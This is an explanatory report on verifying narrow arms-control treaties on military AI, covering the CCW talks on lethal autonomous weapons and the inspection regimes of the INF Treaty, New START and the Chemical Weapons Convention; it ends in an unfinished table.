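# Verification and Compliance Monitoring in Narrow International Treaties on Military AI

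## What does it mean to verify a treaty?

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. A narrow treaty limits only one class of weapon or one military technique, such as chemical arms or nuclear test explosions. Few states will give up a useful weapon on trust, so many of these treaties let the parties check on one another. This checking is called verification, and governments have decades of practice applying it to missiles, chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

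Verification has seldom been applied to artificial intelligence (AI), and an armed drone shows the difficulty. The drone may run a program that waits for a remote operator to pick a target and order the shot. A different program can make the same aircraft an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The airframe, camera and missile can be identical in both cases. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that an observer may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them.

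Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside, but the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Verification has rested on physical measurements like this, which experts on either side can check for themselves. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is nothing comparable for AI yet.

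### From evidence to response

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, though states have been discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. So suppose, for example, that two neighbouring states, A and B, each own 200 armed drones and agree that no drone will fire without an operator's order.

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party is doing. For example, party A's satellites photograph party B's airfields, and A's antennas pick up the radio traffic between B's drones and their operators. This gives A limited facts, such as that eleven drones flew on Tuesday and received no control signal for four hours.

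Verification means using monitoring and other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. A's analysts, for example, have to decide what the four hours of silence mean. The drones may have been hunting on their own or flying a survey route unarmed, or the radio link may have failed. Usage of the term varies slightly. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats verification as the whole process from gathering information to reaching a judgement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* separates information gathering from judgement, which it places "at the political level".

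The political judgement of compliance should be treated as a separate step, because ministers can decline to declare a violation even when analysts report that one is probable. In the United States, intelligence agencies supply the factual evidence and the State Department leads the work on compliance (U.S. Department of State, 2024). A's government might decline to accuse B over the silent drones because it needs B's cooperation elsewhere, or because an accusation would reveal how well its antennas work. In *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) found that success in resolving such disputes often depended on political rather than technical considerations.

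Enforcement is whatever pressure brings a violator back into compliance. UNIDIR uses the word strictly, for coercion through political pressure, sanctions or force, and reserves it to the UN Security Council. In a treaty between two states, the injured party must rely mostly on its own measures. A, for example, could convert its own drones or leave the treaty. Good evidence of a violation does not guarantee that any of these measures will work. The U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, its 2010 report on the New START nuclear treaty, that when the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little except publicise the violation and prepare for attack. American officials still list verifiability and enforceability as separate requirements. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at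 the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) promised the Senate agreements that are "verifiable and enforceable".

### Nitze's standard

The best-known answer to how sure A must be came from Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, during the Senate's 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty. He considered verification effective if a state can catch the other side exceeding the limits "in any militarily significant way" early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Under this standard, two illegally converted drones hardly matter, but a hundred might. If A needs six months to build up its air defences, proof that arrives one month before an attack comes too late, however solid it is.

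UNIDIR calls complete verifiability, meaning the detection of every breach, both unachievable and unnecessary. The INF Treaty would not have met that standard. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate, reviews the violations that Washington listed: nearly 200 prohibited journeys by missiles on their launchers, two missiles left at a base after they should have gone, and some launchers parked just outside the agreed boundary of a site. He attributes most of them to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and judges none militarily significant. Over the same period, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles.

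A little arithmetic shows why large violations are easier to catch. Let inspectors pick ten of B's 200 drones at random each year, and assume, generously, that they can recognise a converted drone when they examine one. If B has converted 20, the chance that all ten picks miss is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34.

The inspectors therefore have about a two-in-three chance of catching B in the first year and a 96 percent chance within three years. If B has converted only two drones, the figures drop to 10 percent and 27 percent. The U.S. Senate committee reasoned the same way about counting warheads on Russian missiles. It held that clean inspections were stronger evidence against cheating when there were more of them and when the suspected scheme was larger.

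Whether a violation is significant also depends on how many weapons the treaty allows. Fifty hidden missiles would add 5 percent to a force of 1,000 but 50 percent to a force of 100. In 1991 testimony that a senator read into the Congressional Record (2010), former US Secretary of Defense Harold Brown said that verification becomes more important as the number of weapons falls.

Whether verification meets Nitze's standard also depends on the strength of the state doing the checking. The Secretary of Defense told the committee in 2010 that Russia could not cheat significantly under New START, partly because of the inspections and also because American submarines at sea would survive an attack whatever Russia added. Inspections that are enough for a strong state could leave a weak one exposed, which matters for any treaty with many parties.

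In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker amended the standard, adding that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even when these pose no immediate risk. The Senate committee observed that Nitze had left out deterrence. Fear of being caught may be enough to stop B from cheating, even if the system's real chance of catching B is modest.

### Missed violations and false alarms

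Verification can fail in two ways. A missed violation occurs when a party breaks the treaty and the others conclude that it is complying or never suspect a breach. A false alarm occurs when a party complies but the others conclude that it has cheated.

Detection failed under the INF Treaty. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. Until then the United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any; Hafemeister puts the number at 72. The Soviet Union replied that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, and none of the three countries was a party. The United States concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. Whether they had violated it is arguable. The United States had missed the missiles partly because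 its negotiators had not asked about missiles held by allies, in part to avoid discussing similar ones in West Germany.

The false alarm concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a US–Soviet agreement that capped the explosive power of underground nuclear tests. American analysts estimated that power from seismic waves. The same explosion sends stronger waves through some rock than through others, so the analysts had to correct for the difference between the American test site in Nevada and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Their correction was much too small, which made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. In 1987 the American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably violated the treaty, and President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Scientists took direct measurements at Semipalatinsk in 1988, and President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.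 Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on testing in 1987, believes politics shaped the original finding, because the charge relieved pressure on the United States to join a complete test ban.

A state can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If A treats every silent drone as a violation, it will miss fewer real ones but accuse B more often over broken radios. Software makes this tradeoff worse. Lamberth and Scharre consider a device that alerts inspectors whenever a weapon's code changes, and warn that an innocent update just before a conflict could look like cheating.

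Even a real discrepancy may have an innocent cause. Suppose inspectors find a missile carrying more warheads than its owner declared. The U.S. Senate committee thought it reasonable to infer deceit if the owner had never declared that many warheads on any missile of that type. If some missiles of that type do carry the larger number, a single mismatch could be a clerical error, and only repeated mismatches would suggest a deliberate scheme.

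The overall record of verification is hard to judge because nobody can count the violations that everyone missed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though earlier inspections that concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Some critics think the worst case is weak verification that people mistake for strong, because a government with a false sense of security neglects its other defences (Heritage Foundation, *Verification and the New START Treaty*).

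### The basic tools

Most verification systems start from a declaration, a party's formal statement of the weapons, sites or activities that a treaty covers. B would list its 200 drones by serial number and base. The other side can then check the list against what it finds. A drone found anywhere without a listed number is a violation, whatever its software.

States then check declarations from a distance and on site. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence for watching other parties. A state needs no permission to pass a satellite over another country, but only a few states own good satellites, and their cameras cannot see inside a hangar. Remote sensors are instruments that take measurements far from the activity or monitor a site unattended. For example, the network that monitors for nuclear tests has about 300 stations.

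Routine inspections are scheduled visits to check whether a declaration is accurate. Challenge inspections take place at short notice when one party suspects another of a violation and demands an inspection. UNIDIR describes challenge inspections as rare and contentious, and notes that in treaties with many parties, a governing body usually has to approve the request or at least not block it.

A confidence-building measure reduces suspicion without limiting any weapon. B might notify A before a large drone exercise, so that A's analysts do not mistake it for preparations to attack. These measures can be voluntary or part of an agreement. They can support verification but do not replace it.

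### Terms from AI

Proposals for checking military AI use several computing terms. A model is the part of an AI system that recognises things or makes decisions. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as the label "truck". Training builds the model by adjusting those parameters over many examples. Inference is running the finished model, as a drone's computer does in flight. Training a large model takes a great deal of computation, far more than using it once. People can copy, leak or steal a finished model. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that controls on computing power are most effective at the training stage.

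The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each of which is called a FLOP. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run large models. If 1,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second and run without pause for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform roughly 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they ran can therefore calculate an upper limit on the training that took place there.

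A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file; it changes if the file changes and does not reveal the file's contents. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggests recording hashes of a weapon's software so that inspectors can later check whether anyone has altered it. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not what the software does or whether the weapon is running that file. Attestation addresses the question of what is running by means of a cryptographically signed statement that hardware generates about its identity or what it has run. An inspector who relies on attestation has to trust the chip and the secret key used to sign the statement.

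### What makes a treaty narrow

The INF Treaty shows how a narrow treaty can set its scope to make verification easier. As Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, told the House Armed Services Committee (2014), it banned American and Soviet land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Although the worry was nuclear attack, banning the whole class let inspectors treat any such missile as a violation without checking whether its warhead was nuclear. According to UNIDIR, negotiators chose a total ban over a small permitted number for a similar reason, since a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit.

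Even a narrow treaty can depend on a distinction that inspectors can't see. The agreement between A and B covers only one kind of weapon, but whether a drone is legal depends on its software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest, for example, that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Inspectors could then ignore the code, but both sides would also have to give up remotely controlled drones of this kind, to which neither objected.

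## Which narrow rules on military AI are states discussing?

Governments and researchers have proposed four kinds of narrow rule on military AI. An inspector would have to look for something different under each, so how hard a rule is to check depends on what it restricts.

States are discussing bans and limits on autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). These rules would restrict the weapon itself, so inspectors would need to know its design, including its software.

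A duty of human control over each attack restricts how forces use a weapon. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have drones that can fire on their own, and each state promises that an officer will approve every strike. A could not learn whether B keeps its promise by inspecting B's drones, because the same drone can strike with or without approval. A would need evidence of what B's officer knew and ordered for each strike. States are discussing human control in the CCW as well, though in looser terms than approval of every strike.

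Verifying a rule on nuclear launch requires observing deployment, meaning how a state has set up its command system and whether any route from warning to launch bypasses a person. States guard those arrangements closely. So far they have made political promises, such as the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese leaders that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The remaining idea, proposed by researchers, is to make states declare or limit large training runs. Inspectors would count AI chips and the hours they run, without needing access to any weapon. They could not tell from this count whether the finished model will guide drones or read X-rays. The draft text in the CCW talks does not mention computing.

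### The draft text

The CCW has 128 parties and regulates particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of national delegations, to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The mandate includes the phrase "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the elements could end up in a treaty or a political declaration.

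The Group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented. He described the process at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Speech-recognition software produced the UN transcripts of these meetings, so their exact wording is not official.

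### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) defines a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that, with no operator stepping in, can identify a target, select it and attack it. The definition still applies if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, so a drone that an officer sends to hunt for any tank in a valley would be a LAWS.

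The Group adopted its final report by consensus at a session that began on 4 September 2026 and ran past midnight. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the new characterisation in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with resulting loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair explained on the last day that the Group understood this to depend on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its main function or its designers' purpose. The Group had considered proposals based on function and purpose but did not adopt them.

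That choice affects what an inspector must see. Here is what A would have to examine under four possible definitions, if B insists that its drones are not autonomous:

| A drone is autonomous if | A would have to examine |
|---|---|
| B designed it to attack without an operator | Design documents, contracts and training manuals |
| It is able to attack without an operator | Hardware and software, again after every update |
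| It has attacked without an operator | Records of the attack |
| It is small and carries a weapon | The aircraft, from outside |

The bottom row is the blanket ban on small armed drones that Lamberth and Scharre suggested. The second row is the September characterisation. Under this characterisation, A would not have to prove B's intentions, since a drone with an autonomous mode would meet it even if B called that mode an emergency backup. But B would have to show that its drones lack an ability that a software update could add overnight.

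The characterisation also has an exception that depends partly on how a system is used. The Chair distinguished a class of targets, within which the system picks what to attack, from a specific group that the personnel planning the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. His explanation implies that the same drone could fall outside the characterisation when an officer sends it against one identified column of tanks, but inside it when the officer sends it to find any tank. An inspector would therefore need to see the order as well as the drone's code to tell whether the characterisation applied.

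Sari also questions where the weapon begins and ends. Under the older phrase "functionally integrated", a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair said that the newer phrase, "operating together", means the same, but Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the device that spots the target and the one that approves it may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. An inspector at B's airfield might see only part of the weapon, while the software that selects targets runs on a server elsewhere.

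The characterisation of LAWS only decides which weapons the rules cover, so even a firm finding that a drone is a LAWS would not establish a violation. The December text prohibits the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. IHL requires forces to distinguish civilians from military targets, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. States may use other LAWS as long as they follow these rules.

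### Human judgement and control

The December text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of LAWS within international law. It then lists measures that states should take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
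- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike. A commander could, for instance, limit a drone to two hours, ten square kilometres and five strikes, and let its software choose the targets. Turkey put on record in September that it did not read the references to control as requiring constant direct human control. Italy described control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly".

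Some of these limits would be easier to check than others. The text does not oblige B to declare any of its limits, but if B had declared the two-hour limit, A could time the flight by radar and might be able to count the strikes from satellite images. The text's requirement that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate the weapon's effects would be harder to check, because A would need to know what the commander understood about the software.

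The September report keeps the requirement of control and human judgement, but in less detail. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version drops the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it covers only international humanitarian law, while the draft covered international law as a whole. Removing design makes compliance harder to check, because a weapon's design exists before any attack and an inspector could at least ask to see it.

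The final version also dropped the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which delegations had argued over all year. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants complained before the March session that the terms had disappeared from the draft. The terms were back by July, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's requirements on all four. The day before adoption, the Chair introduced a revised draft and acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms in IHL, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Of the four, traceability would matter most to an inspector, because a traceable system keeps some record of how it reached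 a decision, which an investigator could use after an attack.

### Testing, legal review and verification

Under the December text, states should test LAWS, including through realistic simulations, and conduct legal reviews when they study, develop or acquire them. In a legal review, a government's own lawyers assess whether using a new weapon would break the law. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must already conduct these reviews under Article 36. Under the December text, states should also review any later modification that significantly affects how the weapon finds and attacks targets.

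A state carries out all of these checks on itself. B would build the drone, test it and review its legality, and A would learn nothing unless B chose to tell it. The text encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, taking into account national security and commercial secrets. Each state must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate if something goes wrong.

By September, even these self-checks had gaps. France told the preparatory meeting that experts still needed to discuss legal reviews of modified systems and the technical characteristics of tests. The United States also wanted more time on when and how states should review modifications. The gap on modifications is serious for software, because a review of the version B bought may be of little use in judging the version it is flying two years later. During the September debate on simulations, one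 delegation had to ask for the word "realistic" to be restored, according to a United Nations transcript.

Under the provision of the December text closest to traditional arms control, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these when no longer needed. Inspectors know how to visit factories and count stockpiles, but here they would first have to decide which weapons could not be used lawfully. The Chair removed the provision from the revised draft, explaining that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

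The December text has no provisions for verification. It has no declarations of weapons, no inspections and no body to hear one state's complaint about another. The Chair's summary of the September report does not mention any such measures either. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting, the French delegate lists "verification measures" among the report's contents, but this is probably an interpreter's error. The phrase appears where the Chair's list has control and human judgement, and the French word *contrôle* can mean either control or checking.

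Some delegations have signalled how much they would share. Before the report was adopted, Turkey said that nobody should read it as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their IHL obligations, which it called a "confidence building and transparency measure". India wanted a forum where states could discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home. A state could not use such exchanges to establish whether a particular drone had attacked without an operator.

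### Is existing law enough?

Nearly everyone in the talks accepts that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether states need new rules on top of it.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also argues that the weapons have advantages that could reduce harm. The United States objects more to the wording. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it argued in 2025 that human control was a new term, not a requirement of IHL, and that states understood it differently. It wanted the Group to spell out existing IHL requirements in detail, along with measures to help states meet them. The American position has some merit, because a vague standard lets every government declare itself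 compliant.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that go further than international humanitarian law (IHL), and in August it proposed two. One would ban lethal autonomous weapons systems that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating IHL, because IHL protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

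The ICRC's other proposal would restrict LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, all of which can change. For example, a civilian bus carrying soldiers may no longer be carrying them by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change. Earlier versions of the rolling text included this restriction.

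Both proposals would give an inspector a clearer question than IHL does. Under IHL, whether an attack was proportionate depends on what the commander knew and expected at the time. A weapon's target profile, the description it matches against its sensor data, is part of the system, so an expert could in principle establish before an attack whether it includes people. The expert would need access to the software, and the answer might still be ambiguous. A drone may need to recognise people in order to hold its fire, and a small change could make it use the same function to attack them.

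Austria makes a different argument for new law. It told the preparatory meeting that without new law, states risk a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". This is a weakness in relying on IHL alone, because states A and B could both review the same drone in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. A new instrument could settle some of these differences even if it had no inspectors. The additions the ICRC proposed in August include no verification provision.

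### The November 2026 conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the Seventh Review Conference, where CCW parties would decide what to do with the report. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority.

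By late October, two plans had been proposed for the next stage. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Schialer was due to chair the committee handling the issue. A group of seven countries wanted to move faster, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and Løvold sees this as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons. However, General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a large majority there cannot override an objection in the CCW.

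The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The legal news service Jurist reports that delegates approved a draft final document giving the Group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. The old mandate covered only elements of an instrument. The parties kept Schialer's two-year timetable but not his commitment to a protocol. They put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the Group will make a recommendation once it has drafted the text.

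About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar number, though Jurist describes that count as including states merely open to negotiating. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers the technology. At the preparatory meeting, China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

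European governments took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the group of seven states, along with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. France said in September that it could support a negotiating mandate but would work towards one that everyone could accept. Britain stressed preserving consensus in its statement and did not call for a treaty.

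The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Under the consensus rule, supporters of a protocol will still need the United States and Russia to accept it in 2028. If they want inspections, they will also have to persuade Turkey, which has objected to any duty to share source code.

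## How have treaties on a single kind of weapon been checked?

Governments have run inspections under arms treaties for decades, though the draft rules on autonomous weapons provide for none. The INF Treaty on land-based missiles, New START on long-range nuclear forces and the Chemical Weapons Convention set out especially detailed procedures. The bans on blinding lasers, landmines, cluster munitions and biological weapons have little or no official checking, yet countries have complied fairly well with some of them.

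### The INF Treaty

Verification of the INF Treaty began with an exchange of data. The full text, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), includes a memorandum in which each side listed its missiles and launchers, with their locations and dimensions. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough, by those dimensions, to hold a banned missile. They could only measure smaller ones from outside.

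Both sides checked these lists in 1988 through a round of baseline inspections. A team flew to an agreed airport and, between four and 48 hours after landing, named the site it wanted to see. The host then had nine hours to get the team there, which left little time to hide something as large as a missile. When the inspectors arrived, an escort told them how many missiles and launchers were at the site and gave them a diagram. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to look around. They could use tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, and could post people at the exits. They could not take photographs themselves, so an escort took them on request with an instant camera that produced a print for each side.

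Each side then destroyed its missiles while the other watched. Inspectors first checked that the missiles at the elimination site matched the number and type the owner had announced. The owner could burn a missile, blow it up or, in a limited number of cases, launch it. The owner kept the warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the owner could reconfigure them for weapons the treaty did not cover, so inspectors never had to examine a warhead's design.

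Destroying the existing missiles would not prevent either side from building more, so each side also monitored a factory in the other's country. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia had assembled the banned SS-20 and later assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* describes the thirty American inspectors who lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules rocket plant in Utah.

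Large shipments had to leave through a single monitored gate, and sensors covered the other exits, which were limited to two. Before a shipment big and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 reached the gate, the factory had to declare whether it contained a missile. Inspectors weighed and measured the vehicles and let through any that were too small or too light. If the factory declared a large missile, inspectors could measure its canister and make an image of the contents. Eight times a year, they could look inside a canister and measure the missile's stages, the sections of a rocket that each have their own motor.

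The protocol allowed a permitted missile to have one stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned one. Inspectors at Votkinsk could therefore tell the SS-20 and SS-25 apart by measuring all the stages, although Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical. The protocol lists no radiation detectors among the equipment for the gate.

The neutron measurements were for inspections elsewhere, such as at missile bases, where missiles sat in closed launch canisters. If the Soviet Union declared that a canister held a permitted missile, inspectors could not look inside and could only examine and measure the canister from outside and take a radiation reading. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Neutrons from the plutonium in a warhead pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one, so inspectors could tell which missile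 was inside without learning much about the warheads.

Gate monitoring would be less useful for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because a drone could receive its targeting software after it left the factory.

The INF Treaty had only two parties when it was signed, but many of the missiles were in allied countries. The protocol lists points of entry for inspectors in seven of them, including Britain, Italy and Czechoslovakia. *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a historical study, explains that the two powers needed these countries' consent to inspect. INF inspectors had no role when West Germany destroyed its own Pershing IA missiles. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine divided the inspections of American sites among themselves, according to *START and INF Treaty inspections* (2012). States might need similar consent for autonomous weapons, for example if a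 drone flies from one country while its targeting software runs on a server in another.

### New START

New START took effect in 2011 and capped long-range nuclear forces instead of banning them. Russia and the United States could each deploy up to 700 missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 1,550 warheads by the treaty's count. A missile over the limit looks the same as a permitted one, so inspectors have to be able to identify individual missiles.

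For this reason every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. The two sides exchanged full lists twice a year. Between lists, they notified each other of changes, such as when a missile was moved to another base or sent to be destroyed. Suppose Russia lists missiles 101 to 130 at a base and an American inspector finds number 140 there. If number 140 is on the list for another base, Russia may have failed to send a notification, and the Americans can ask why. If it is on no list, Russia did not declare it. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

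To hide an undeclared missile, a state would have to keep the missile, its crew and its launcher away from every base that inspectors might visit. Serial numbers would work for drones too, but they would identify the aircraft, not its software.

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were for places such as storage depots and test ranges, which held only non-deployed weapons. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host's crew covered the warheads and opened the front of the missile so that the inspectors could count the covered objects. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

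According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, New START counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead instead of counting the weapons on board, although a bomber can carry many more. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an inspector would have found nothing to count. The rule made the warhead total less accurate but easy to check.

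Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military research centre, notes that Russia kept to the warhead limits but that its suspension ended the treaty's inspections and notifications. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). In the treaty's last three years, the United States therefore had to judge Russian compliance mainly from its own satellites and intelligence.

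Some proposals would restore part of what was lost. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, argues that a new treaty should focus on inspections and information sharing, not numerical limits. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would not require visits. Crews would put satellite-readable markings on mobile launchers and uncover a missile's warheads as a satellite passed overhead. The satellite could not distinguish real warheads from decoys, but the count would give an upper limit on the number of real ones.

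### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. They form 18,528 possible pairs, far too many for each pair to arrange mutual inspections. The parties instead fund the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 100 OPCW inspectors.

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds and any factories that made them. Inspectors visit to compare the stockpile with the declaration. They stay at the plant during destruction and use cameras and other instruments to confirm that everything the state declared goes in and that none of it comes out as a usable weapon. The parties declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of this in July 2023. But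 the procedure covers only what a state declares. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that Syria used chemical weapons and did not comply with inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The convention also has to deal with ordinary industry, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and also of mustard gas. The convention sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules:

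- Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and chemicals that have almost no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. A plant that handles more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year must be on its government's declaration, and one that handles more than ten tonnes is open to inspection.
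- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. The thresholds are 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection.

A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice of a visit. The inspectors compare its records with the declaration, walk through the plant and check that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. They may also analyse samples on site. A company might worry that this would reveal its recipes, so the analyser's software can run in a "blinded" mode that compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. This is a simple information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret but shows the inspector only the agreed answer.

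Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI is a harder case because sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of AI chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. That is true of sarin, but much of the OPCW's work in industry concerns chemicals that do have civilian uses. Its inspectors check these by counting tonnes and looking for the few chemicals that a legitimate plant would not contain. An inspector of drone software would need an equivalent to look for, and it is not clear what that would be.

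Their point about speed is stronger. They note that the convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have barely changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The parties first revised the convention's schedules of chemicals in 2019, to add the Novichok nerve agents. A treaty on military AI would probably need to update its technical lists far more often, and the parties could disagree over each update.

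### Bans with little or no checking

Four other agreements on single kinds of weapon have no routine inspections:

| Agreement | What parties report | Who checks the reports | What a suspicious party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
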